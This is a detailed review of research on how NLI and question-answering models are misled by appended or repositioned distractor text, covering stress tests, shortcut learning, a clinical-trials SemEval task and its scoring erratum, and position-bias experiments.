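Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, trained the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, then ran the 2018 tests on them. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran the same tests on the smaller "base" versions of BERT and RoBERTa and on DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, and averaged the results of five training runs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

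| Model | Tested by | Original pairs | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Aspillaga and colleagues | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 |
| XLNet-large | Aspillaga and colleagues | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | Aspillaga and colleagues | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 |
| DistilBERT | Delbari and Pilehvar | 82.1 | 60.1 | 54.6 | 80.1 |
| BERT-base | Delbari and Pilehvar | 84.3 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 82.3 |
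| RoBERTa-base | Delbari and Pilehvar | 87.5 | 63.0 | 57.1 | 85.2 |

Length mismatch now lowers accuracy by only two or three points, but the hypothesis tests still lower it by 18 to 31. Accuracy on the negation tests is 55% to 57%, well above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, although Delbari and Pilehvar describe these results as close to chance. Model size made little difference, since RoBERTa-large scored only one or two points higher than RoBERTa-base on the hypothesis tests.

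*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports a much smaller loss. Accuracy fell from 90.6% on the original matched pairs to 83.1% on word overlap, 76.8% on negation and 89.5% on length mismatch. The size of the failure therefore varies among models that do well on MultiNLI, though negation again did the most harm.

Aspillaga and colleagues suspected that length mismatch was harmless because it changed the premise. To check this, they added "and true is true" one to five times to either the premise or the hypothesis. With XLNet, additions to the premise did not change accuracy. One addition to the hypothesis lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but further additions raised it, and with five it was almost back to its original level. The other two models behaved similarly.

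No measure of overlap can explain this. In the "turbulent history" pair, five tautologies would leave 4 of 26 hypothesis words matched, so a model that relied on that share should do worse with five than with one. A model that relied on the share of matched premise words should instead do worse when text is added to the premise. Jaccard similarity would be the same whether one tautology or five were added, and whichever text they were added to. The result also counts against hypothesis length as the cause, because the longest hypotheses did the least damage. Aspillaga and colleagues concluded that lower lexical similarity is not enough to distract these models.

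Why accuracy recovers is unclear. Perhaps the model ignores five repeated tautologies because they resemble nothing in its training data, whereas a single tautology still looks like an extra claim in an ordinary sentence. Aspillaga and colleagues looked for unusual patterns in XLNet's attention weights, which govern how much each word influences the others, and found none.

They also concluded that these models cannot handle strong negation words, but the evidence for that is weaker. The negation phrase lowered XLNet's score by 11 points more than "and true is true" did, but lowered BERT's by only 4 points more. Besides containing "not", the negation phrase is also longer and harder to parse. A fairer comparison would use a phrase of equal length and difficulty without a negation word.

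### Entailment collapses and contradiction survives

Of the two labels that can turn into false neutrals, entailment had much lower scores than contradiction. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the ordinary BERT had F1 scores of 83.3 for contradiction and 19.2 for entailment on word overlap, and 81.1 and 2.4 on negation. ESIM showed the same split, with 76.4 and 27.6 on word overlap, and 72.7 and 12.0 on negation.

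Aspillaga and colleagues report the matching error in BERT and XLNet. On the negation test, entailment became neutral at a rate of 93% for BERT and 91% for XLNet. These must be percentages of the entailment pairs rather than of the errors. BERT got about 43% of all pairs wrong, so if 93% of its errors were entailment pairs labeled neutral, those pairs would make up 40% of the set, but no label accounts for more than 35.4% of it.

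Another explanation fits the split better than word overlap does. A model may have learned to answer neutral whenever the premise leaves part of the hypothesis unsupported, and may wrongly apply that rule to tautologies. This mistake would change entailment to neutral, leave contradictions alone, and have no effect when the text is added to the premise, which matches BERT's results.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2022) found evidence that transformers follow such a rule. In *Simple but Challenging*, they gave BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa pairs of short sentences whose correct label was neutral. The models labelled at most 28.3% of the pairs correctly and called a large share of them contradictions. For instance, they judged that "The apple is expensive" contradicts "The banana is expensive". The models recognized neutral much more often when the hypothesis repeated the premise and added a new claim,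 as in "The apple is expensive and the orange is juicy". Putting two new claims in the hypothesis, as in "The banana is sweet and the orange is juicy", helped much less.

Luo and colleagues also paired premises and hypotheses at random from the standard test sets. Such pairs should share few words, so a model that treats low overlap as a sign of neutral should do well. The models got more than 32% wrong and again labelled many as contradictions, so low overlap alone evidently doesn't lead them to answer neutral. They do answer neutral when a supported claim is followed by an unsupported one, and a tautology attached to an entailed hypothesis has that form.

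He and colleagues provide further evidence against overlap, from an attempt to train the shortcut out of BERT without showing it any tautologies. They first trained a small classifier on suspected clues only, including the shared and unshared words, their Jaccard similarity, the presence of "not" and the difference in length. They then kept that classifier fixed and trained BERT on the product of the two models' probabilities:

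p(label) ∝ p_clues(label) × p_BERT(label)

BERT learns little from an example if the clues already give the correct label a high probability, so it learns mostly from pairs where they don't. At test time, He and colleagues used BERT alone.

The method worked on HANS, a test set in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but often does not follow from it, as when "The doctor visited the lawyer" is paired with "The lawyer visited the doctor." On the part of HANS with rearranged words, BERT's F1 score for pairs that are not entailed rose from 7.8 to 70.9. The method barely helped on the stress tests, where BERT's entailment score fell from 19.2 to 15.0 on word overlap and rose from 2.4 to 4.3 on negation. If one overlap shortcut caused the failures on both HANS and the stress tests, a method that largely removed the HANS failures should also have reduced the stress-test failures.

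The small classifier did fairly well on ordinary pairs, with 65.4% accuracy, and on the word overlap test, with F1 scores between 50 and 58 for all three labels. He and colleagues took this as a sign that the phrases may affect models through something other than overlap and negation. Their negation results support this less clearly, since the classifier's entailment score there was only 37.5.

The unsupported-claim explanation has problems too. It doesn't explain why accuracy returns when the tautology occurs five times, unless the model stops treating the repeated text as a claim. RoBERTa's errors were also the opposite of what the explanation predicts. According to Aspillaga and colleagues, it mostly mistook neutral pairs for entailment, at a rate of 89% on word overlap and 85% on negation. This result needs an independent check, because mixing up the two label codes in the analysis would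 produce the same figures, and it seems odd that a model so similar to BERT would err in the opposite direction with about the same accuracy. So far the explanation is inferred by combining experiments that had other purposes. A direct test would attach tautologies and ordinary irrelevant clauses of equal length to the same entailed hypotheses, and compare how often each makes the model answer neutral.

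### The information is still there

A model such as BERT condenses the whole input into a list of 768 numbers, and a small classifier on top turns the list into a label. When an added phrase leads to a wrong answer, the list may no longer distinguish the labels, or it may still distinguish them but the classifier assigns the wrong one. To find out which, Delbari and Pilehvar left the trained model unchanged, collected the lists for the altered pairs, and fitted a new linear classifier to them using the correct labels.

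For BERT, the new classifier scored 80.9% on the word overlap test and 80.1% on the negation test, compared with 82.4% on unaltered MultiNLI pairs. BERT's own classifier had scored 59.0% and 56.0% on the two tests. RoBERTa and DistilBERT gave similar results. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the models encode information that their answers don't reflect, and that the boundaries between labels were fitted to MultiNLI and are misplaced for the altered pairs.

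The scores somewhat overstate the new classifier's success, because part of it comes from fitting the particular examples. When Delbari and Pilehvar shuffled the labels, the classifier still reached about 48%, well above the 33% expected by chance. But this applies equally to the unaltered pairs, and the gap between altered and unaltered pairs is only about two points. The phrase seems to shift the representations of many pairs in a similar way, moving the entailed ones across the boundary into neutral without scrambling them.

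The new classifier's success narrows down the cause, because redrawing the boundaries between labels could not repair a model that had lost the information in the original sentences. But users still get the original model's wrong labels, and the new classifier needed labelled examples that contained the phrase. Delbari and Pilehvar also retrained BERT on a version of MultiNLI in which all three labels were equally common at every level of word overlap. Its overall accuracy on HANS fell slightly, from 65.0% to 63.9%. They didn't run this experiment on the tautologies, but it is another case in which removing the statistical link between overlap and label failed to remove the errors blamed on it.

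### Large language models

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, found that recent large language models are substantially more robust than BERT-style models when the test data differ from the training data. The recent models would therefore probably lose less accuracy on the tautology tests, though this finding does not measure their performance on those tests.

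An older result, from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), is less encouraging. GPT-4 labelled 85.6% of standard pairs correctly but only 54.3% of a set aimed at negation shortcuts. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the negation set to 58.3%, while giving it three worked examples lowered it to 49.7%. GPT-4 is several generations old, and these figures are not scores on the 2018 negation test.

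*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* has the most recent evidence that large language models still use clues in the data. It tests them by removing words instead of adding any. If a model can still label pairs from which all the nouns are missing, it must be using something other than the full meaning. The paper measures the share of above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100 × (s_altered − c) / (s_clean − c)

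Here s is the score on altered or clean pairs, and c is the score expected by chance. With nouns removed from the pairs, the systems that answered directly all kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models.

The models might have memorized MultiNLI, which has been public for years. To rule that out, the researchers had two other language models write hypotheses for sentences from Wikipedia text too new to be in any training data, and volunteers checked the labels. Of the 368 new pairs, 168 imitated MultiNLI's style and 148 avoided its known clues. Without nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the imitations (50% to 75%) than on the pairs without clues (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words such as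 "not" and "never", the seven models tested did better on the pairs without clues. Memorization cannot explain either result. But the sample is small, one volunteer checked most of the pairs, and the hypotheses without clues were longer.

Language models can use such clues but do not necessarily need them. On intact pairs that lacked these clues, all eight models were right 93% to 98% of the time. A model that can work out the answer may keep it when "and true is true" is added, but tests that remove words cannot show whether it does.

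The same study also found that altered input pushed several models towards a single answer. When the nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to at least 96% of the MultiNLI pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 87%. When the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest, DeepSeek's R on MultiNLI rose from 22% to 49%. Much of the apparent loss was therefore a general preference for one label. The same seems to be true when BERT answers "neutral" to entailed hypotheses with a tautology attached. Anyone who runs the 2018 tests on a language model should therefore report how often it gives each label, along with its accuracy.

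None of the scores given here for the three distraction tests comes from a current frontier model. The newest are from 2025, but they are for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which date from 2018 and 2019. The scores are good evidence about fine-tuned models of that kind, but they don't show whether a fixed tautology would still mislead the large language models now in use.

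## A clinical test set with appended definitions

Teams in a 2024 competition on clinical trials tested larger language models, including GPT-4, on statements with appended text. The competition was Task 2 of SemEval, a yearly series of contests in which teams run their systems on the same test data. Jullien and colleagues organised the task and built its test set, NLI4CT-P, in which 1,500 statements have an added medical definition.

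The premises come from 1,000 breast cancer trial reports in ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government database. Each premise is one section of a report, covering who could take part, what treatment they received, the results, or the adverse events. Some items use the same section from two reports and compare the trials. The hypothesis, or statement, makes a claim about the section in about 20 tokens. The only labels are entailment and contradiction.

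### Building the altered statements

The data contain 1,700 original statements for training, 200 for development and 500 for testing. Jullien and colleagues applied each kind of alteration three times to every test statement, producing 5,000 altered versions. The table shows how each kind changes the example in their paper, the statement that the trial's treatment lasts 14 days. The trial report supports that statement.

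| Alteration | Test items | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1,500 | The treatment plan "has a duration of 14 days" |
| Contradiction rephrasing | 1,500 | The treatment "spans an entire year" |
| Appended text | 1,500 | A definition of "lacks energy", then the original statement |
| Numerical paraphrase | 224 | The treatment lasts 2 weeks |
| Numerical contradiction | 276 | The treatment lasts 3 hours |

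ChatGPT wrote the new versions, except for the thesaurus definitions, and people corrected its errors. The numerical groups are smaller because many statements contain no numbers. The organisers left the training statements unaltered so that models could not learn the patterns, and described the alterations to the teams only after testing ended.

The printed example has its definition at the start, but this may not be typical, because two test items that teams reproduced have the definition at the end. In *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Gema, Hong and colleagues (2024) show a claim that neither of two trials recorded any adverse events, followed by "crypt is a pitlike depression or tubular recess." In *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Liu and Thoma (2024) show a claim about how many patients responded to a breast cancer drug, followed by a definition of a bladder tumour and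 the sentence "most tumors are benign."

Neither definition is relevant to its trial. The bladder example also makes a factual claim about whether most tumours are benign. Such items are harder to defend as label-preserving than the nearly circular definition of "lacks energy".

Jullien and colleagues write on the task's website that language models struggle with complex reasoning when the premise and hypothesis are long, and that some of the alterations, including this kind, were meant to exploit this. But a definition adds little to the length of a long pair, and it adds a claim that the report does not support, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with length.

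### Consistency and Faithfulness

The task has two scores for altered statements. In both, y is an original statement, x is an altered version of it, and f is the system's answer, with 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction. Consistency covers the N altered versions whose correct label is the same as the original's:

Consistency = (1/N) Σ (1 − |f(y) − f(x)|)

Each item scores 1 if the answer stays the same and 0 if it changes. Faithfulness covers the versions whose correct label differs from the original's, and only those where the system answered the original correctly:

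Faithfulness = (1/N) Σ |f(y) − f(x)|

Here an item scores 1 if the answer changes.

A made-up example with five altered statements shows how the scores work. The report supports statement A, that a treatment lasts 14 days, and contradicts statement B, that it lasts 14 weeks. The model labels both as entailment, which is correct only for A.

| Altered statement | Correct label | Model's answer | Consistency | Faithfulness |
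|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with a definition added | Entailment | Contradiction | 0 | not counted |
| A paraphrased | Entailment | Entailment | 1 | not counted |
| B with a definition added | Contradiction | Entailment | 1 | not counted |
| A changed to "a year" | Contradiction | Contradiction | not counted | 1 |
| A changed to "3 hours" | Contradiction | Entailment | not counted | 0 |

Consistency is 2/3 and Faithfulness is 1/2. The model earns a Consistency point for B although it was wrong both times. Jullien and colleagues intended this because they wanted to measure whether a system treats equivalent statements alike, whatever its answer. But this means that a model that always gives the same answer has perfect Consistency. Accuracy on the same three items would be only 1/3.

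### The published scores and their correction

The 25 systems with published descriptions averaged 0.67 in Consistency and 0.719 in Faithfulness, according to the task paper. Only one system reached 0.8 in Consistency. Jullien and colleagues concluded that systems were better at changing their answers when the meaning changed than at keeping them when it did not.

These Consistency figures are wrong. In a later *Erratum*, the organisers explain that their program had calculated accuracy on the label-preserving items, without comparing the answers to those for the original statements. They recalculated the scores for all 25 systems, and the table shows both versions of Consistency for seven of them.

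| Team and model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency as published | Consistency corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM (Mixtral) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| NYCU-NLP (SOLAR) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Edinburgh (GPT-4) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| DFKI-NLP (Mistral) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| UniBuc (SOLAR) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Concordia (BART) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
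| SEME (RoBERTa) | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The corrected Consistency scores average 0.78, and ten systems reach 0.8. The *Erratum* describes the paper's overall conclusions as unchanged, but the comparison with Faithfulness changes. The 25 Faithfulness scores in the task paper's table average 0.69, and the reported average of 0.719 seems to leave out Concordia. On average, the systems were therefore better at keeping their answers than at changing them. Among the ten systems with the highest F1, the two scores are close, at 0.81 for Consistency and 0.83 for Faithfulness.

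Concordia now has the highest Consistency, for the reason the made-up example suggests. Its Faithfulness of 0.03 means it almost never switched to contradiction when the meaning changed, so it must have answered entailment nearly every time. Its F1 of 0.66 is not evidence of skill either, because always answering entailment earns 0.67, as Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi (2024) report in *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2*.

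The Faithfulness scores appear to have the same fault, although the *Erratum* calls all the other metrics valid. Aguiar and colleagues tried a medical language model that always answered contradiction, and its official Faithfulness was 1.00. Under the formula, it should have no score, because only altered statements whose originals the model got right are counted. Those originals are all entailments, so this model got none of them right. Its accuracy on the altered statements is 1.00, because they are all contradictions. Liu and Thoma's best Faithfulness score, 0.9039, also looks like an accuracy. It equals 781 out of 864, and 864 is the number of all altered statements whose label changed, including any whose originals the model got wrong.

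If so, a system can raise its Faithfulness just by answering contradiction more often. Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024), in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, also warn that high Faithfulness may reflect only a tendency to answer contradiction when the input changes.

### How much of Consistency comes from definitions

Consistency combines all the alterations that keep the label, so it cannot show how a system handles added text. Liu and Thoma count 4,136 such items, made up of 3,224 definitions, paraphrases and numerical paraphrases, and 912 contradiction rewrites of statements that the report already contradicted. The formula counts these rewrites under Consistency because their label was contradiction both before and after the change.

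| Items in the Consistency score | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Definition added | 1,500 | 36% |
| Paraphrase | 1,500 | 36% |
| Contradiction rephrasing of a false statement | 750 | 18% |
| Numerical paraphrase | 224 | 5% |
| Numerical contradiction of a false statement | 162 | 4% |

Other teams' figures confirm the count of 4,136 items. *DFKI-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Verma and Raithel, 2024) reports that 750 of the definition items, 750 of the paraphrases and 91 of the numerical paraphrases are entailments. These 1,591 items are 38% of 4,136, so always answering entailment would score 0.38. Aguiar and colleagues report exactly that score from the organisers' original program. With only 3,224 items, the score would have been 0.49.

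The 912 rewrites change the meaning, so it is odd to include them in a test of equivalent statements. Their labels also need checking one by one. Jullien and colleagues reason that a rewrite that contradicts the original statement must also contradict the report, but a sentence that contradicts a false claim can be true. If a report gives 14 days, "it lasts 14 days" contradicts the false claim "it lasts a year". The people who reviewed the rewrites may have removed such cases.

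Because 36% of the items add a definition, very different systems can have the same Consistency. A score of 0.80 could come from a system that keeps 45% of its answers when a definition is added and all of them otherwise, or from one that keeps all of its answers when a definition is added but only 69% otherwise.

### Scores on the definition items alone

Two team papers give separate scores for the definition items, and a third gives enough figures to estimate one. All three scores are accuracies, because they come from the organisers' original program. Liu and Thoma's scores for the separate alterations confirm this for their paper, since they combine to give its published Consistency of 0.73. Random guessing would score 0.50 on both the definition items and the paraphrases, because half of each are entailments.

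| System | Definitions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Thoma, label only | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Liu and Thoma, one chain of reasoning | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Liu and Thoma, vote over several chains | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Verma and Raithel, five versions | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, definitions filtered out | about 0.71 (estimate) | 0.70 |

Both teams that left the definitions in did much worse on those items than on paraphrases. In Liu and Thoma's voting system, definition items account for 57% of all errors on the label-preserving items, and excluding them would raise its score from 0.73 to 0.82. Accuracy on the original statements would be a better comparison than accuracy on paraphrases, because a poor paraphrase can itself cause errors. The 1,500 definition items come from only 500 statements, so they provide less independent evidence than items from 1,500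 separate statements would.

Aguiar and colleagues found no such weakness in their three combined RoBERTa models, which scored about the same on appended definitions as on paraphrases. But those models were right only 55% to 56% of the time overall, which left little room for the definitions to lower their accuracy.

Verma and Raithel also report separate F1 scores for entailment and contradiction. On paraphrases, their best model scored 0.73 for entailment and 0.70 for contradiction. On definitions, it scored 0.57 and 0.70. Since each group has 750 items of each label, these scores are enough to work out how many the model got right:

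| Correct label | Right on paraphrases | Right on definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | about 77% | about 47% |
| Contradiction | about 66% | about 82% |

The F1 scores for contradiction were equal, but with definitions the model answered "contradiction" far more often. As a result, it misclassified many more entailed statements and correctly classified some more contradicted ones. BERT made similar errors on the tautology tests, except that it labeled the entailed pairs neutral, which is not an available label here.

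Appended definitions therefore hurt the model only on the entailed statements, which are the only ones whose correct label is open to dispute. On the contradicted statements, the model did better with definitions than with paraphrases. The prompt makes the entailed labels more disputable, because Verma and Raithel asked whether the report implies the statement and counted "No" as contradiction. A trial report does not imply a definition of a bladder tumour, so "No" is a reasonable answer even when the rest of the statement is true.

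The UniBuc team's prompts vary in the same way. For eligibility criteria and adverse events, the team asks the model whether the statement is correct, and appending a true definition does not change that. For treatments and results, the team asks whether the statement can be deduced from the report. Testing the same statements with only this question changed would show how much of the failure comes from the instructions.

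### Why models reject the longer statements

Liu and Thoma examined the reasoning of their system, which they built by fine-tuning Mixtral, an open language model, on explanations written by GPT-4. For each test item, the system generated at least ten chains of reasoning and took a majority vote. On the bladder tumour example, seven chains ended in contradiction and three in entailment. They concluded that the model tends to answer contradiction when information occurs only in the statement, even if that information is factually correct.

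This supports the unsupported-claim explanation of the tautology results, in which a model rejects a hypothesis because the premise leaves part of it unsupported. Reasoning seems to make such rejections more common. Accuracy on definitions was 66% when the model gave only a label and 58% when it reasoned first, while accuracy on paraphrases stayed at 78%. A model that checks a statement piece by piece is more likely to detect that the report never mentions the bladder. Reasoning also raised Faithfulness from 0.81 to 0.90, but answering "contradiction" more often would have that effect too.

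Reasoning does not always have this result. Gema and colleagues print a reasoning chain for the "crypt" example in which the model checks the claim about adverse events and correctly answers entailment. They do not report separate scores for definitions, so their paper does not show how often GPT-4 rejected such statements.

Low word overlap is the main rival explanation, since a definition adds words that the report lacks. Verma and Raithel's error analysis gives it only partial support. Among their training examples, the ones that were easy for their model shared more words with the premise and were more often entailments than the hard ones. The hard examples with high overlap were mostly contradictions that the model misclassified as entailments. High overlap therefore seemed to push the model towards predicting entailment. They found no matching tendency for low overlap to lead to predictions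 of contradiction, which would be needed to explain the definition errors. However, the training examples had no definitions, so this evidence is indirect.

### Removing the definition first

Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues avoided the problem by cutting each statement down to the first sentence that contains the word "trial". This filter will remove nearly any definition from a medical thesaurus. They found that their model, SOLAR, worked better with the filter, though they give no scores for the comparison.

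Their other results suggest the filter worked. They report scores for every other kind of alteration, and subtracting these from their published total leaves about 71% correct on the definition items. That is close to their 70% on paraphrases, whereas the other two teams have a clear gap between the two scores.

The filter may also explain much of UniBuc's corrected Consistency of 0.84, the same as GPT-4's. When the filter restores the original statement exactly, the model receives the same input twice, so its answer should not change. If the filter did this for all 1,500 definition items, the system kept its answer on only about 75% of the rest.

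The team acknowledges that the filter loses important information when a claim needs two or more sentences. They also tried asking the model to extract the relevant sentences from the statement, which handled those cases but took longer. They were working with a single laptop-class graphics card with 6 GB of memory, so they chose the filter.

UniBuc also shortened the premises by having the model summarise each report section in at most 350 tokens. In early runs on claims about a single trial's results, this raised F1 from 0.55 to between 0.63 and 0.72, but information missing from the summaries then became a major source of errors. Giving the model the statement while it summarised did not reliably help, because it sometimes copied the statement into the summary. In one case, the statement included a 10-year period that was not in the report. The summary contained only a note that the report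 had no information about that claim. The system then reused this summary for a different statement about the same trial, concerning a gain of 10 kilos.

NYCU-NLP, which had the highest published Consistency, may have used something similar to UniBuc's filter. Jullien and colleagues list "Intervention Reduction" among its methods without describing it. The name suggests a step that undoes the alterations before the model answers. If so, the best published result is also weak evidence of how SOLAR itself handles a definition.

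Whether such steps count as robustness depends on what is being tested. A hospital that uses the whole system cares only whether the final answer is right, so a reliable way to discard irrelevant text would be an improvement. Asking the model to pick out the relevant sentences comes close to that, because the model has to judge relevance, which is the ability the definitions are meant to test. The "trial" filter instead relies on a word that happens to separate the claims from the definitions in this dataset, much as a model may rely on "nobody" to recognise contradictions in SNLI.

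The filter could also do harm outside the competition. Suppose someone submits the statement "The trial treatment lasted 14 days. It cured every patient." The filter removes the second sentence, and a system that correctly finds the 14 days in the report would approve the whole statement.

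## Experiments that move the added text

Naik and colleagues always put their tautology at the end, and Aspillaga and colleagues varied which text received it but not its position within that text. Moving the added text can show whether a distractor does more harm at the start, in the middle or at the end, and whether a model misses the evidence because the added text has shifted the evidence's position. It can also show whether a model trained on distractors that always occur in one position learns to judge relevance or only learns to ignore text in that position. Most of these experiments come from question answering, where a passage corresponds to the premise.

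### A misleading sentence at the end of a paragraph

Jia and Liang worked with SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, in which every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. Their main method makes a misleading sentence in four steps:

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else, using antonyms and similar names or numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
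2. The program picks a fake answer of a suitable type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. A set of about 50 rules turns the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and other workers discard sentences that are still ungrammatical or that conflict with the correct answer.

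Up to five versions of the sentence remain. The program tries each one at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder test adds one of them at random. The scores below are F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. The average for the random sentence is the mean of the 16 published scores.

| Paragraph | 16 models, average | People |
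|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| With a random misleading sentence | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| With the worst of up to five | 36.4 | 79.5 |

Adding a random sentence gives a fairer comparison between people and models. In the harsher test, up to five groups of people answer the same question and only the worst result counts, so ordinary mistakes lower the human score. With a random sentence, people lost about 3 points and the models lost about 29.

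The added text did not have to make sense to lower scores. When a search program chose ten words to lower scores as much as possible, the average score of four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When the program could choose only from common words, and not also from the question's words, the average was 46.1. Because the program searched for harmful words in both cases, ten arbitrary words would probably lower scores much less.

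Jia and Liang call the models' weakness overstability, meaning that a model treats a sentence as an answer because it resembles the question, even though a few changed words make it irrelevant. BERT's errors on the tautology tests are closer to the opposite, because the model changes its answer when the added text doesn't change the correct one. The two failures may have different causes, so fixing one might not fix the other.

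### Retraining with the distractor in one place

Jia and Liang also trained a model on paragraphs with misleading sentences. It then did well on their test, but its score fell by more than 30% when the misleading sentence came first and the fake answers came from a new list. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, trace this failure to the training data. The last sentence of an ordinary paragraph sometimes contains the answer. When a misleading sentence is always added at the end, the last sentence never contains the answer, so a model can learn to reject it. Inserting the misleading sentence at a random place leaves the distribution of the answer's distance from the start and end of the paragraph almost unchanged, so position doesn't help the model identify the misleading sentence.

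To test this, they retrained a strong model of the time on SQuAD with misleading examples mixed in, varying only the position of the distractor. For comparison, the top row shows the same model trained without misleading examples.

| Place of the distractor in training | F1 with distractor last | F1 with distractor first |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 42.5 | 41.5 |
| Always last | 79.5 | 52.0 |
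| Always first | 60.2 | 79.8 |
| Always in the middle | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Random | 76.3 | 77.4 |

Before retraining, the distractor's position barely affected the score, and random placement gave a similar 40.5. Retraining with the distractor always last created a gap of nearly 28 points between the two tests, while retraining with it always first created a gap of about 20 points in the other direction.

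Wang and Bansal's conclusion that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence is probably too strong. After training with distractors at the end, the model scored 83.8 on unaltered paragraphs, compared with 84.7 before, and a model that skipped every last sentence should have lost more. Most of the training examples had no distractor, so training still rewarded finding answers in the last sentence. The model may instead have learned to avoid answering from a last sentence that closely resembles the question.

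Some of what the model learned also carried over to other positions. Its score rose by about 10 points when the distractor came first, compared with 37 points for the position it had trained on. But when the distractor was in a random position, the score was only 59.0, and in 77% of the remaining errors the model took its answer from the distractor.

Training with the distractor in the middle worked nearly as well as random placement, possibly because the middle is a different sentence number in each paragraph and so is harder to recognize than the first or last place. Neither test in the table has a distractor in the middle, so these scores would not show whether the model had learned to treat that position differently.

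The fixed list of fake answers gave the model another cue, since after seeing "Chicago" as the false answer to many questions about places, it can learn to avoid it. Wang and Bansal found that a model trained on the fixed list lost about 4 points when the list changed, and that drawing fake answers from other SQuAD questions removed the loss. Position was therefore the larger cue. A training set in which every altered hypothesis ends with "and true is true" fixes both the position and the wording of the added text.

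### Position habits without distractors

Models can also learn to rely on position from ordinary text if the answers are concentrated in one place. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) selected the 28,263 of 87,599 SQuAD training questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the paragraph. They trained three models on this selection and compared them with models trained on a random sample of the same size.

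| Model | F1, random sample | F1, first-sentence answers only |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.5 | 27.9 |
| BERT | 85.1 | 37.5 |
| XLNet | 88.3 | 45.3 |

The BERT model trained on the selection scored 85.8 on test questions with answers in the first sentence and 12.1 on all others. It had learned to answer questions, but almost only from the start of the text. Shuffling the sentences of each training paragraph raised its overall score to 81.9.

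Ko and colleagues also removed most of the habit without shuffling, using a relative of the method that He and colleagues used against clues in NLI. They calculated how often answers occur in each sentence position and combined this with the model's own prediction during training:

p̂(i) = softmax( log p(i) + g(X) · log b(i) )

Here p(i) is the model's probability that the answer starts or ends at word i, b(i) reflects only how common answers are in that sentence position, and g(X) is a weight the model learns for each example. Like the earlier method, this one uses only the model's own prediction at test time. BERT's score rose to 81.6 with the learned weight, but only to 42.2 with the weight fixed at 1.

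The selection was deliberately extreme. When BERT was trained on all of SQuAD, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence, it scored 88.7 on questions answered there and 88.6 on the rest, so ordinary SQuAD did not produce a measurable preference for the first sentence. Wang and Bansal's results suggest that a skew in part of the data can be enough to teach a model a preference about position. Misleading examples made up only 20% of their training set, though the rule about position held in all of them.

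*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) tested language models that summarized long documents and cited passages as evidence. All the base models tended to underuse the middle of the document. Training on shuffled documents could reduce this bias, but it led to lower-quality citations and evidence than ordinary training.

An NLI model may be less prone to such a habit, because it chooses a label rather than a span of text. But the habit might still affect it indirectly. In the BERT model trained on first-sentence answers, the internal representations retained more information about individual words near the start of the passage. A classifier that uses those representations could also neglect later evidence, though Ko and colleagues did not test one.

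### Medical distractors at the start, middle and end

The most direct recent comparison uses exam questions for doctors. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added an irrelevant sentence to each patient description to suggest a wrong answer. The sentence either gives a medical detail about someone other than the patient or uses a medical term in a joke or metaphor. In one question, the correct answer is "smudge cells", a wrong option is "teardrop cells", and the added sentence mentions that an aunt's parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers.

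GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model, wrote eight candidate sentences for each wrong option and discarded those that pointed to the correct option. It then answered the question with each remaining sentence added, and the researchers kept the sentence that most favoured a wrong answer. Two doctoral students from a medical school reviewed 100 of the resulting questions and judged that none of the added sentences changed the correct answer.

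In the standard version, the distractor comes at the end of the patient's description, just before the question. Hong and colleagues then moved the same sentence to the middle or the start. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the nine models, averaged over the two types of distractor.

| Model | No distractor | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B | 51.5 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 29.1 |
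| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
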